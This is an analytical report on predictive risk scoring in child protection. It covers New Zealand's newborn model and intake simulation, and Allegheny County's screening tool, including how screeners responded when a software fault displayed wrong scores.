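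The first of those steps already affects some families more than others. In an essay on the blog Reimagining Social Work, Keddell described a "visibility bias" in which people who receive benefits, or whose children attend schools in poor areas with their own social workers, are in regular contact with professionals who make referrals. Māori and Pacific families are over-represented in both groups. Keddell accepted that poverty increases the risk of abuse but thought the agency's figures probably exaggerated the increase. A national survey of how much abuse actually occurs would help settle the matter, but New Zealand didn't have one.

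Children in benefit families made up 33% of the birth cohort but 83% of those with findings. The benefit system may be an efficient place to look for children in danger, or the agency may find abuse mostly in the families it looks at most closely. The data are consistent with a mixture of the two, and a high AUC cannot separate them because the model is tested against the same findings it was trained on.

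Vaithianathan and colleagues had acknowledged that the model could not detect hidden abuse, and they wrote "maltreatment finding" throughout to remind readers that the outcome was an administrative one. Dare recommended extending the databases to cover as many children as possible, which would reduce the focus on families on benefits but put more families under observation. Neither the wording nor the wider coverage corrects for uneven reporting.

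Keddell and other critics also feared that a high score would stigmatise families. Dare's answer was to restrict who saw the scores and to keep help voluntary. This would have prevented some of the harm, but turning down help can still count against a family, which would make an offer prompted by a score less voluntary. In a later ministry focus group, one social worker was annoyed to find "the parents didn't engage" in case records, since parents had every right to decline.

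### Why the minister stopped the newborn study

Ministry researchers then tested a broader model covering all newborns, using records from the benefit, child protection, corrections, health and birth registration systems. In *Not on My Watch!*, a thesis on the episode, Ballantyne (2021) writes that they supported the idea much more cautiously than the original team had. They had considerable trouble linking the databases and recognised that contact with the agency was an imperfect proxy for abuse.

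Both studies had looked back at old records. Officials now wanted to follow about 60,000 newborns, score them at birth and see over two years whether the high-risk children came to harm. Staff would not act on the scores, because doing so could distort the results. If a family got a nurse because of a high score and the nurse prevented the abuse, a correct warning would look like a false positive.

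Anne Tolley, the new Minister for Social Development, received the plan in November 2014. She wrote on it "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" and ordered officials to stop. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin interviewed Tolley for their teaching case *Governing by Algorithm* (2022). They explain that she thought the plan meant withholding services from children the ministry knew to be at risk, which the ministry had not intended. The decision became public only in July 2015, when Tolley released the page with her handwritten note.

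Dare defended the study in the press a few days later. He wrote that the children "would have received exactly the same services" as without it, and accused Tolley of inflammatory rhetoric. He was right that no child would have lost help because of the study, but the ministry would have held a warning about each high-scoring baby and not acted on it. If one of those babies had died, his point would have been little comfort. Officials could have avoided most of this difficulty by saving the birth records and calculating the scores two years later. That would have tested the model's accuracy without giving officials warnings they would not act on.

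Tolley also told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin that bureaucrats or academics had developed the model with no real understanding of what happened in practice. She couldn't see what an official would say at the door of a family that had done nothing wrong, and she doubted that the public had accepted the idea. Brendan Boyle, then the ministry's chief executive, later concluded that an agency cannot simply add such a tool to established practice and has to win its professionals' support. The ministry may also have lacked the staff to help all the families the model would have identified.

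By the time of the controversy, Vaithianathan had already concluded that the newborn model would not go ahead. The ministry had said in April 2015 that it would test prediction only for children already reported. In a statement from her new university, AUT, *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool* (2015), she called this plan "worlds away" from her team's proposal, which could identify children more than two years before abuse occurred. Members of the team later built the screening model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

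### A separate test on reported children

The April announcement concerned a different tool, which would score a child only after a referral, to help staff at the national contact centre decide whether to screen the case in. Tolley allowed this work to continue in a simulation that had no effect on real families. Rea and Erasmus (2017) describe the model and the simulation in *Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project*.

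The model used 17 variables to predict whether a child would, within two years, have a substantiated finding, a recommendation for a formal family meeting or agreement, or another referral that staff screened in. Rea and Erasmus tested it on 28,033 children from 2014 and set it to screen in 63% of them, the same share as the staff had. The model's choices matched the later outcome 66% of the time, compared with 60% for the staff's. The comparison favours the model because it was trained to predict that outcome, while the staff were mainly trying to judge immediate danger.

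The model did not have access to ethnicity, and adding it improved accuracy by only one percentage point. Rea and Erasmus report that the model improved decisions for all ethnic groups, with more children of concern screened in and fewer of the others. Their detailed figures are less reassuring:

| | All screened in: staff → model | With a later concern: staff → model | Without one: staff → model |
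|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand European | 75% → 70% | 78% → 80% | 70% → 57% |
| Māori | 66% → 79% | 71% → 86% | 58% → 68% |
| Pacific | 66% → 60% | 74% → 72% | 59% → 51% |

Overall accuracy rose in each group. But among Māori children with no later concern, the share who would face a needless assessment rose by ten percentage points, while it fell for the other two groups. The model would also have identified many more of the Māori children who did have a later concern. Rea and Erasmus could not tell whether staff had been overlooking Māori children who needed help or whether the outcome measure exaggerated those children's risk, as Keddell had argued about the earlier model.

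In the experiment, 54 social workers read 27 case summaries and decided how to respond to each. For 12 of the cases, they then saw a "Background Risk Indicator" and could change their decision. The indicator was a dial showing how many similar children had gone on to have an intervention or another screened-in referral. The researchers paired high, medium and low scores with cases of serious, possible and low concern.

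Workers changed about 15% of their decisions, and a quarter of the workers changed none. All but two of the 96 changes went in the direction the score suggested. High scores had more influence than low ones. In cases of possible concern, a high score raised the share screened in by 13 percentage points, while a low score reduced it by 7 points, a reduction that was not statistically significant. In cases of low concern, the share screened in was 26 points higher among workers who had seen a high score than in the comparison group. Part of that gap must have existed before they saw the score, since only 19% of them changed their decision.

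This pattern fits defensive practice, in which a high score is riskier to ignore than a low one. Rea and Erasmus also suggest that risk aversion and a blame culture played a part, and they warn that the tool could increase referrals for assessment overall. The number of changes may have been modest partly because workers had committed to a decision before they saw the dial. Rea and Erasmus acknowledge that this could have produced anchoring or confirmation bias. Some workers said in the focus groups that the score only confirmed what they had decided, while others used a high score as a prompt to read the case again.

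The experiment also found no "unsafe" decisions, but the researchers defined these narrowly, as downgrading a case from a response within 48 hours to a 20-day response or a less urgent one. Workers were told to disregard the score in very serious cases, and they did. A needless investigation prompted by a misleading high score would not have counted as unsafe. Because the researchers assigned the scores to fit their design, the experiment could show whether workers shifted their decisions towards a score, but not whether this improved their decisions.

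Rea and Erasmus thought the results were good enough to continue towards implementation. The government released their report in October 2017, after a new ministry, Oranga Tamariki, had taken over child protection. Officials said at the time that they had made no decisions about using predictive models, according to VINE's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017), and a newly elected government was reviewing the wider policy of using data to target social spending.

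### The debate in 2026

The pressures that made prediction attractive remain. Aroturuki Tamariki, the official monitor of the care system, cites in *Responding to reports of concern* its 2024 finding that social workers' decisions were "unduly influenced by available resource". Whitcombe-Dobbs (2025), in *Protecting children, helping parents*, reports that in the year to March 2023 people raised concerns about 51,600 children, and 780 entered care. The government has since cut NZ$14 million from early home visits, the kind of service the 2012 team wanted to offer high-scoring families.

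Supporters of prediction see these conditions as a reason to try again. *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*, an opinion piece from the think tank NZ Initiative, argues that nobody can make consistently good decisions from a large volume of records in about ten minutes, and that Vaithianathan's team found a way to reduce both needless interventions and cases where children at risk are missed. In the 2014 data, the model reduced both errors overall, though not for Māori children. In March 2026, The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, published *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?*, which the social work news service Information for Practice reposted. The article discusses the possible benefits and dangers of using the tools more actively.

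A better score would not add social workers, however. In the focus groups that followed the intake experiment, contact centre staff complained that local offices closed cases the centre had sent them. A worker from one local office said it had no time for families without a clear current problem, even if they were likely to come back. The records also have gaps. When Oranga Tamariki passes a family to a community organisation, it doesn't know whether the help prevented further reports, according to Aroturuki Tamariki's *Data practices*. A developer training a new model would therefore struggle to distinguish families who had never needed help from those who had benefited from it.

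There is no sign that Oranga Tamariki uses a predictive risk model. In June 2026 the ministry answered an official information request about its plans for AI by listing seven tools that it had introduced or was introducing (Oranga Tamariki, 2026). The tools include office assistants, security software, a coding aid, a program that makes documents accessible and an agent that helps staff find policy guidance, and none of them scores children. The list may not cover older statistical methods that the ministry doesn't class as AI. The ministry also said it was investigating other new AI projects for the coming financial year, but didn't name them.

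## Allegheny County, Pennsylvania: how the screening score is built and used

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has about 1.2 million people. In August 2016 its Department of Human Services introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the first automated predictive model to help child protection staff decide which referrals to investigate. The county already had a data warehouse that linked records from 21 sources, including child protection, the county jail and publicly funded mental health services. In 2014 it invited proposals for using those records to predict risk and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan from among 15 bidders. Tim Dare, who had reviewed her New Zealand model, reviewed this one with Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley.

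Before 2016, screeners could look up the records, and the county expected them to. But it gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and it couldn't check whether they had looked. The developers scored old referrals to see how staff had done without a model. Staff had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, only 1% of which led to a removal within two years, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). They had also screened out one in four children the model would have screened in. As in New Zealand, this comparison measures staff against an outcome the model was trained to predict, but it suggests that the old records held information that staff were not using.

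### Which referrals the score can affect

Pennsylvania law divides referrals into two tracks. "Child protective services" referrals allege abuse or severe neglect, and the county must begin an investigation within 24 hours. "General protective services" referrals mostly allege less severe neglect, such as poor physical care, truancy or a parent's drug use, and county staff may screen them out. The software calculates a score for both tracks, but staff use it only for general protective services referrals, so a report that a father has beaten his son leads to an investigation whatever the family's score.

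The neglect track received most of the county's referrals in 2017, 11,751 out of 15,768. Some of these referrals have no score because the data warehouse has no information about the family beyond details such as age and address. In April 2017, about 10% of referrals had no score for this reason.

### One neglect referral, from the call to the decision

Suppose a teacher reports that an eight-year-old girl keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. The girl lives with her mother, her mother's boyfriend and her 14-year-old brother. The family is invented, but the steps follow the process that the county and Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool.)

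1. State staff classify the referral as neglect and send it to the county. A call screener there checks the details with the teacher and adds everyone in the household.
2. The screener looks up the family in the data warehouse and considers the allegation alongside the family's history.
3. The screener runs the tool, which gives every child in the household a score from 1 to 20, including the brother, whom the teacher didn't mention. The girl scores 11 and her brother scores 16.
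4. The screen shows only the higher score, 16.
5. The screener recommends a decision, and a supervisor approves or changes it.
6. If they screen the referral in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home and has 60 days to finish the investigation.

Staff can also order a "field screen", a visit to help them decide whether a full investigation is needed. When the county introduced the tool, it required these visits for children aged three or under, and for families with a fourth referral in two years and no previous investigation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2019).

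A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. Screeners read the allegation and the records before running the tool, so they have usually formed an opinion by the time they see the score. In an early survey, more than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records again after a high score, mostly because they had already checked them or knew that the score used the same data. Not searching again reduces the risk of counting old records twice, but screeners may also fail to recheck the file when a score is unexpected.

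Showing only the highest score among the children in a referral raises the scores of larger families. By design, 15% of children in the developers' data score 18 or more. The average neglect referral involves more than two children. If two siblings' scores were independent, at least one would reach 18 in 28% of referrals (1 − 0.85²). Siblings' scores tend to be similar, so the true effect is smaller. In the developers' figures for version 2, 24% of all referrals had a score of 18 or more and a child young enough for the high-risk protocol.

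### What the screener sees

The screener sees one of three displays. The thresholds in this table come from an April 2024 paper by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the latest to give them in full.

| | When it applies | What appears | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | Highest score is 18–20 and at least one child is under 16 | A "high-risk protocol" label, without a number | Screen in |
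| Low-risk protocol | Highest score is 1–12 and every child is 7 or older | A "low-risk protocol" label, without a number | Screen out |
| Ordinary case | All other referrals | The score, on a bar running from green (1) to red (20) | None |

Sources differ slightly on the age limit for the high-risk protocol. Rittenhouse and colleagues give it as 16 or under, while the on-screen message refers to children under 16.

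The girl's referral is an ordinary case because her brother scored 16. The screener would have seen the high-risk label if he had scored 18, and the low-risk label if he had scored 12. One child can have the high score while another meets the age condition, so a 17-year-old's record can trigger the high-risk protocol for a referral about a much younger sibling.

Hiding the number keeps screeners from anchoring on it, but it also keeps them from distinguishing an 18 from a 20, and the default may influence them more than a number would. It is easier to override a default to add an investigation than to avoid one. A supervisor has to approve screening out a high-risk referral, and the county requires a written reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screening in a low-risk referral needs no supervisor's approval.

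### Version 1 and the end of the re-referral score

Version 1 used two logistic regression models. One estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years if staff screened the referral in. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened it out. The screener saw the highest score from either model for any child. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, give the example of two siblings, one scoring 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, the other 7 and 11. The screener would see 15 but would not know which model it came from.

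A high enough removal score also triggered a "mandatory screen-in" message, though supervisors could override it. The county chose the threshold to identify as many children as possible who were at risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury.

Version 2 replaced this system in late 2018 and predicted only removal. Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons for dropping re-referral. People sometimes report a family repeatedly because of a custody dispute, so a high re-referral score did not necessarily suggest serious harm. Screeners often thought that referrals with high re-referral scores did not need investigating. When the team compared both scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral scores added nothing to the removal scores. Black children are also more over-represented among initial referrals than at any later stage, so predicting referrals tended to carry that imbalance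 into the scores.

These are good reasons, but dropping re-referral left the tool predicting only an event in which the agency itself takes part. The county had defended re-referral as an outcome independent of the agency, because people in the community make the reports.

### The data and method in later versions

Both versions used child protection, jail and juvenile probation records, along with some mental health and addiction records. For version 2, the developers added birth records. They dropped data on public benefits and most of the mental health data, because the county's current records no longer matched the older ones used for training. Some diagnoses had become much more or less common in the data only because the categories had changed. The county had no automatic check for such shifts at first. (A separate software fault also showed screeners some wrong scores.)

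The developers originally left the current allegation out of the score, expecting screeners to assess it themselves and combine their assessment with the score. Screeners asked for the allegation to be included, and the county agreed because this increased screeners' confidence in the tool. Including it also made double counting more likely, because a screener who raises their estimate of the risk when an allegation sounds serious may not realise that the score already takes it into account.

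The new model used a method called LASSO, which penalises complexity. It chooses the weights *b* that minimise

(lack of fit to past cases) + *λ* · (|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + …)

The penalty *λ* counts against every nonzero weight, so LASSO sets the weights of less useful variables to exactly zero. It kept 126 of the 451 available variables. The developers also tested more complex methods but chose LASSO partly because it was easier to maintain and check.

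Version 2 had an AUC of 0.76, compared with a revised figure of 0.70 for version 1. The developers had first reported 0.77 to 0.78 for version 1, but they had put some siblings in the training data and others in the test data. Siblings share much of their family history and may enter care together, so the test was too easy, and the county later lowered the figure.

The developers updated the model in January 2019 after another change in the available data, and version 3 followed in July. In a July 2026 paper, Rittenhouse and colleagues still call version 3 the most recent.

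The low-risk protocol changed more than the high-risk one. When it began in November 2018, it covered only the 4% of referrals with a score below 11 and no child under 12. In October 2019 the county widened it to scores up to 12 and children as young as seven. The eight-year-old girl's referral would not have qualified under the original rule because of her age.

### How often staff follow the protocols

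In the version 1 period, staff investigated only 61% of the referrals marked "mandatory", so supervisors were willing to override the tool. The county said that many of these referrals concerned teenagers with long histories, and that screeners did not think the allegations seemed like abuse or neglect. It pointed out that such children also had a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm, and considered directing them to other services instead of investigating.

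Staff later followed the high-risk default much more often. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared children on the neglect track in the 19 months before the county introduced the tool with those referred after the October 2019 changes. The researchers calculated scores for the earlier group retrospectively.

| Risk group | Screened in before the tool | Screened in after October 2019 |
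|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31% | 19% |
| Low | 36% | 27% |
| Medium | 47% | 40% |
| High | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol | 51% | 82% |

Before the tool was introduced, staff screened in children from the medium, high and high-risk protocol groups at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate rose by 31 percentage points for the protocol group, whose cases were screened in by default, but barely changed for the high group, which had no such default. This suggests that the default influenced them more than the score did, although children in the protocol group also had higher predicted risk.

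Staff who follow the default more often are not necessarily following it blindly. Among children under the high-risk protocol whom staff investigated, 51% received services, compared with 48% before the tool, so the additional investigations were not obviously wasted. The share of screened-out children whom the agency removed from home within 180 days fell from 2.5% to just under 1%, so screening out more low-risk referrals did not visibly leave more children in danger.

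The comparison can't establish how much of this the tool caused, because the two periods are three years apart, other policies changed, and the later one includes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for these differences where they could and concluded that the tool and the accompanying changes together brought modest improvements.

In late 2017, overloaded screeners stopped running the score at the proper point. Several colleagues were on leave or had left and more calls were coming in, so the screeners first sorted referrals into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious, relying on their first impressions of the allegation instead of the score. Some referrals in the last group turned out to be high-risk a week or two later. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and the county later admitted that it was lucky to notice. It then gave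 the screeners extra support and began monitoring how long each referral waited for a score.

### Where the feedback loop remains

Only call screeners and their supervisors see the score, not investigators, caseworkers or judges. This should prevent the most direct form of feedback, in which an investigator who knows that a family scored 20 might look harder for reasons to remove the child, and the removal would then make the score seem correct. Hiding the score can't prevent this completely, because an investigator who receives a minor allegation may guess that the family scored highly. In 2019 the county said it would explore showing scores to investigative supervisors, but according to its 2024 paper, investigators and caseworkers still did not see them.

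The training data also helps, because the developers trained version 2 only on referrals that staff had investigated, which made up 45,801 of the 82,211 records of children in referrals. In the earlier invented example of two equally dangerous groups, the removal rate among investigated families is 5% in both (40 of 800 and 15 of 300), so a model trained only on those families would not rate the high-scoring group as more dangerous.

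This correction works only if the investigated families resemble uninvestigated families with similar records. They may not, since a screener is more likely to investigate a low-scoring family when the allegation sounds serious. The loop also continues because the model still uses a family's earlier contact with the agency as a predictor. State rules used to limit this by requiring unfounded reports to be erased after about 16 months, but since 2018 the law has let counties keep their own copies of erased reports.

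Removal is partly the agency's own act, because judges rule on cases that the agency brings, with evidence that its staff have gathered. The county nevertheless argues that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency, because a judge decides and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers.

The developers linked referrals to records from the children's hospital that most local families use, to test whether the score reflected more than the agency's behaviour. In version 2, children with high-risk referrals had 1.46 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury, and 1.73 times the odds for any injury. This is evidence that the score captures some real danger. The developers also tested whether the score predicted cancer-related visits, which a maltreatment score should not do. The link was weak overall, but among non-Black children the odds of such a visit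 were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group. The score may therefore partly reflect poor health or more frequent hospital use.

### Hello Baby and the tool's status in 2026

The county has also used prediction to offer help to families with new babies, through a programme called Hello Baby. It resembles the original New Zealand proposal and has safeguards similar to those Dare had recommended there. Child Welfare Monitor's *Hello Baby* describes the plans at launch, under which a predictive model would select most of the families for the most intensive support, while parents could also ask for it and clinicians could refer them. The county promised not to keep the scores, use them for child protection or report parents who declined. These promises address the fear that an offer of help could become surveillance, but they were made at launch and don't show how families fared.

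The screening tool remains in use. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, current in September 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes how staff use the score alongside their own judgement and says the county has advised other jurisdictions on similar tools. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts court-ordered removal, which is only a proxy for harm.

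## Allegheny County: what screeners did when the software showed wrong scores

For the first two and a half years that Allegheny County used its screening tool, the software often showed staff the wrong score. Some of its database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could treat parents with a long record as though they had none. The county fixed the fault in February 2019. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) note in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the screeners had not known about it.

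No ethics board would let researchers show wrong scores to staff handling real reports about children, so the fault gave them a rare chance to check whether screeners followed such scores. They reran the model on the right records and compared the result, here called the corrected score, with the score shown on screen.

### How the fault changed the scores

Suppose a hypothetical mother has four earlier referrals and a stay in the county jail. With the correct records, the model gives her child a removal score of 19, which triggers the "mandatory screen-in" label used in version 1 of the tool. If the queries return zero for the referrals and the jail stay, the score might fall to 13 and the label would disappear. The fault affected only the information that reached the model, so a screener who opened the mother's file would still see the referrals and the jail stay.

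Most of the wrong scores were too low. A 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues covers 10,946 referrals from the tool's first 17 months. The score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and correct in 22%, though many of the errors were small. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have been labelled mandatory, 1,958 (69%) lacked the label. Only 41 referrals had the label by mistake.

The model may have given some facts a negative weight, so that losing a record of them raised a family's score. A score calculated later can also differ from the original even when the software works properly, because the details of a case change over time, including who is named as the perpetrator.

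### What the first study found

In their original study, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded referrals that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that were about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals.

| Group of referrals | Share screened in |
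|---|---|
| All referrals, before and after the tool | About 45% in both periods |
| Corrected score high enough for the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| The same group, after the tool | 71% |
| Mandatory label on the screen | 66% |
| Mandatory label on the screen by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |

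The overall rate probably stayed the same because the county investigates as many referrals as its staff can handle. But it investigated more families with very high corrected scores and fewer with low or moderate ones. Screeners therefore took the tool into account, whereas algorithm aversion would predict that they ignored it. Staff also overrode it, closing about a third of the referrals labelled mandatory, even though this required a supervisor's approval.

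The best evidence that screeners resisted wrong scores comes from referrals with shown scores of 11 to 15. Screeners were about twice as likely to screen in one of these referrals when its score was too low as when it was correct. If they had relied on the score alone, the two rates would have been the same. They also screened in around 30% of the referrals with the lowest shown scores. Among referrals that should have had the mandatory label, the screen-in rate was about the same whatever score appeared, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

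The investigations gave some support to the screeners' decisions. When staff investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Across all investigations, the share that led to a new case rose from 18% before the tool to 21% after it, and the share linked to a case that was already open rose from 19% to 23%. The investigators did not see the scores, but they could see the same family records as the screeners, so their decisions were not a fully independent check.

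### Scores that were too high

The evidence that screeners recognized errors is much weaker for scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, screeners treated these referrals about the same as referrals whose correct score was equally high. If they had recognized the errors, they would have investigated fewer of these referrals.

Cheng and Chouldechova found the same imbalance in 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. They compared referrals with the same shown score and adjusted for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. Screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral if its score was too low, but only about 4 points less likely to screen one in if its score was too high. Without the adjustments, the gap for scores that were too low was 27 points, so more than half of it came from other differences between the referrals.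 These estimates don't account for the size of each error.

Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that scores that are too low may be easier to spot, or that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a safe family. The first explanation fits how the fault worked. A low score looks odd to anyone who has read a family's long record. A score that is a few points too high is harder to spot, because a screener would have to notice that the calculation had left out something reassuring.

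Families with a mistaken mandatory label had the most to lose if staff accepted the label uncritically, and staff investigated 57% of them. That is well above the overall rate of about 45%, though the allegation or a true score just below the threshold may have justified some of those investigations. Staff investigated 66% of all referrals with the label, and De-Arteaga and colleagues take the lower rate for mistaken labels as a sign that staff were more willing to override the label when it was wrong.

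That difference is too uncertain to conclude much from. The 2022 sample contains only 41 referrals with a mistaken label, and if the first study had a similar number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. In the reanalysis, referrals with a mistaken label had roughly 2.4 times the odds of being investigated, compared with similar referrals without one. This result narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. Investigators also seemed less likely to open a case for these families. De-Arteaga and colleagues now describe a "tendency toward automation bias" when the label appeared, a more cautious conclusion than in their first paper.

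### Whether screeners caught the errors

A screener could go against a wrong score without recognising that it was wrong. Someone who decided entirely from the file and the phone call would also investigate more families whose scores were too low, because those families have worse records than their scores suggest. Given the overall shift in decisions after August 2016, screeners probably did not ignore the tool altogether. But the data cannot show whether a screener in any single case spotted an error or paid no attention to the score.

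The faulty scores were also not a random sample. The queries could usually lose history only for families that had some, so families whose scores were too low may have differed from the rest in other ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict the size of a score's error from other facts about the referral. Cheng and Chouldechova found that scores were more often too high for white children than for Black children.

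In the reanalysis, among referrals with the same corrected score, those where screeners saw a score that was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in as those where they saw an accurate one. A screener who recognized the error and allowed for it should treat both groups alike. The extra investigations suggest that the affected families had other signs of danger that neither score captured, which would also explain why investigators opened more cases for them.

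Hindsight may also affect the corrected scores, because researchers calculated them later, when details such as the perpetrator's name could have changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the missing records. But an investigation can reveal new details, so some scores may look too low partly because staff investigated the family.

Staff investigated more of the highest-risk families after the tool arrived, even though the screen never showed the mandatory label for most of them. Staff were as likely to investigate the families without the label as those with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most of the unlabeled families still had fairly high scores, and suggest that working with the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the tool led screeners to make better use of old records even when it miscounted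 them, but something else that changed around August 2016 could have had the same effect.

The corrected score can also be wrong about a child, because it comes from the same model, which predicts removal and further referrals with only moderate accuracy. A screener who closed a referral with a correctly calculated score of 19 may therefore have been right. The studies show that screeners' decisions followed the full records more closely than the faulty scores, but they do not show that screeners could recognise a bad prediction when the software was working properly.

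### Why they could disagree with the software

Screeners in Allegheny County could still read the original records, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers elsewhere might lack these advantages. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both probably helped, although they could not test this.

The tool's display may also have helped, because it showed only a score and not the facts behind it. If it had listed them, a screener might have noticed "earlier referrals: 0" for a family with four and reported the fault within days. But busy screeners might also have relied on the list instead of opening the file, and then nobody would have seen the contradiction.

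An agency that wants to rely on its staff to catch errors therefore has to give them time to read the records. A rise in calls can easily take that time away, as it did in late 2017, when overloaded screeners resorted to sorting by first impressions.

### Screeners who had never worked without the score

If screeners could resist wrong scores only because they had learned the job before the tool arrived, that safeguard would disappear as they left. To test whether this was so, Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into three groups. Eleven veterans had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. Sixteen newer screeners had started after it arrived and had each handled at least 300. The other 49, mostly temporary staff, handled a quarter of the referrals.

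Newer screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely than veterans' did. With other differences held constant, each additional point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points among newer screeners and 0.8 among veterans. Veterans also investigated a larger share of families at every score, with a gap of about 10 percentage points at the lowest score and 4 at the highest.

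Experience made no clear difference to how staff handled the wrong scores. On referrals without the mandatory label, when the score was too low, the investigation rate was higher by about 14 percentage points among veteran screeners, 15 among newer screeners and 14 among temporary staff. No group investigated significantly fewer families when the score was too high.

Veteran and newer screeners may have differed on referrals with the mandatory label, which they could close only with a supervisor's approval. When the score was too high, supervisors sent about 5 percentage points fewer of the veterans' referrals for investigation, perhaps because veterans were better at arguing that a family didn't need one. Newer screeners' referrals showed no such drop, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

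These findings are reassuring about new staff, with some reservations. Supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners, which could explain why those screeners investigated more families. Newer screeners worked alongside experienced ones and could ask for their opinion. Many screeners have also worked as caseworkers, so someone new to the hotline isn't necessarily new to child protection. Finally, the study measured how closely decisions followed the scores, not whether the decisions were good for children.

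### Guessing the score

Interviews with hotline staff help explain how they decided when to disagree with the tool. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors about five years after the tool was introduced, and watched most of them at work. Four of the screeners had never done the job without the tool.

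Workers often relied on facts that the model couldn't use. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff closed the referral. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, and staff investigated. Screeners also discounted repeated reports when separated parents seemed to be using the hotline against each other. Workers had good reason to depart from these scores whether or not the software had made an error.

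Most workers knew little about how the model worked. The county had offered three hours of training before the launch, but few of those interviewed could remember learning which facts the model used or how much each one counted. The county withheld these details so that workers couldn't adjust the information they entered to get the score they wanted.

Screeners worked out their own theories of how the tool scored families. After reading the records, they would "gamble on what this score's gonna be", as one put it. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's history mattered. These habits may have made odd scores easier to notice, since a screener who expects a 19 and sees a 12 has a reason to look again.

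The screeners' theories about how the score worked were often right. They correctly believed that earlier referrals tended to raise it. Some still thought it used public benefits records, which the county had dropped in 2018. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then watched the score rise after entering new ones. Workers also believed that larger families got higher scores, although the model gave the number of children a negative weight. They may have been right in practice, because the screen shows only the highest score among the children.

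A screener with a wrong theory about the score, such as that a high number just reflects a large family, may dismiss a useful score and overlook the danger it points to. The secrecy also didn't entirely prevent manipulation. One worker thought certain allegations would unfairly raise the score, and so avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when filling in the form.

### Pressure to agree

Several workers said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgement. Workers described monthly meetings at which the county's analysts discussed how often staff had overridden the mandatory label. They didn't know of any official limit on overrides, but in some months they felt they had made too many. One supervisor described helping screeners decide what to do about high-risk labels on minor allegations, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

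The county's human services department, by contrast, maintains that screeners always have the discretion to treat the score as one part of a wider assessment (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Both accounts can be true, since staff may have the formal right to disagree with the score but find that doing so takes extra work and attracts attention.

An override required a written explanation, which the designers intended to prompt reflection and let workers report bad scores. Workers found this tedious, and some had stopped giving feedback because the replies defended the model, "explaining to you why the score is actually right", as one complained. The software had been showing wrong scores for years, so an agency that discourages such feedback risks missing later faults.

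The pressure was mainly to investigate, since the meetings concerned families whom staff had not investigated despite a high-risk label. This might help explain why scores that were too high had more influence than scores that were too low. But the interviews took place after the county fixed the fault, so they can't show how much pressure screeners felt in 2016 or 2017.

Workers also felt pressure to send fewer families for investigation. Caseworkers, who don't see the scores, sometimes complained about having to investigate families who seemed to pose little risk. One screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool. During the researchers' visit, a supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare caseworkers the extra work. The two supervisors the researchers observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half.

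Kawakami and colleagues interviewed a small group at one office, and people may misjudge the reasons for their own decisions. But the interviews revealed a motive that can't be seen in the decision records.

### What has changed since the fault

These studies describe an earlier version of the tool and an earlier workforce. Staff now seem to override the high-risk label less often. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2023 evaluation found that staff screened in 82% of children under the high-risk protocol after October 2019, compared with 66% of mandatory referrals in De-Arteaga and colleagues' first study. The two figures count different things, and some of the increase may be justified because the newer model is more accurate. But the increase is also consistent with Kawakami and colleagues' report that workers felt less inclined to disagree with the tool than they once had.

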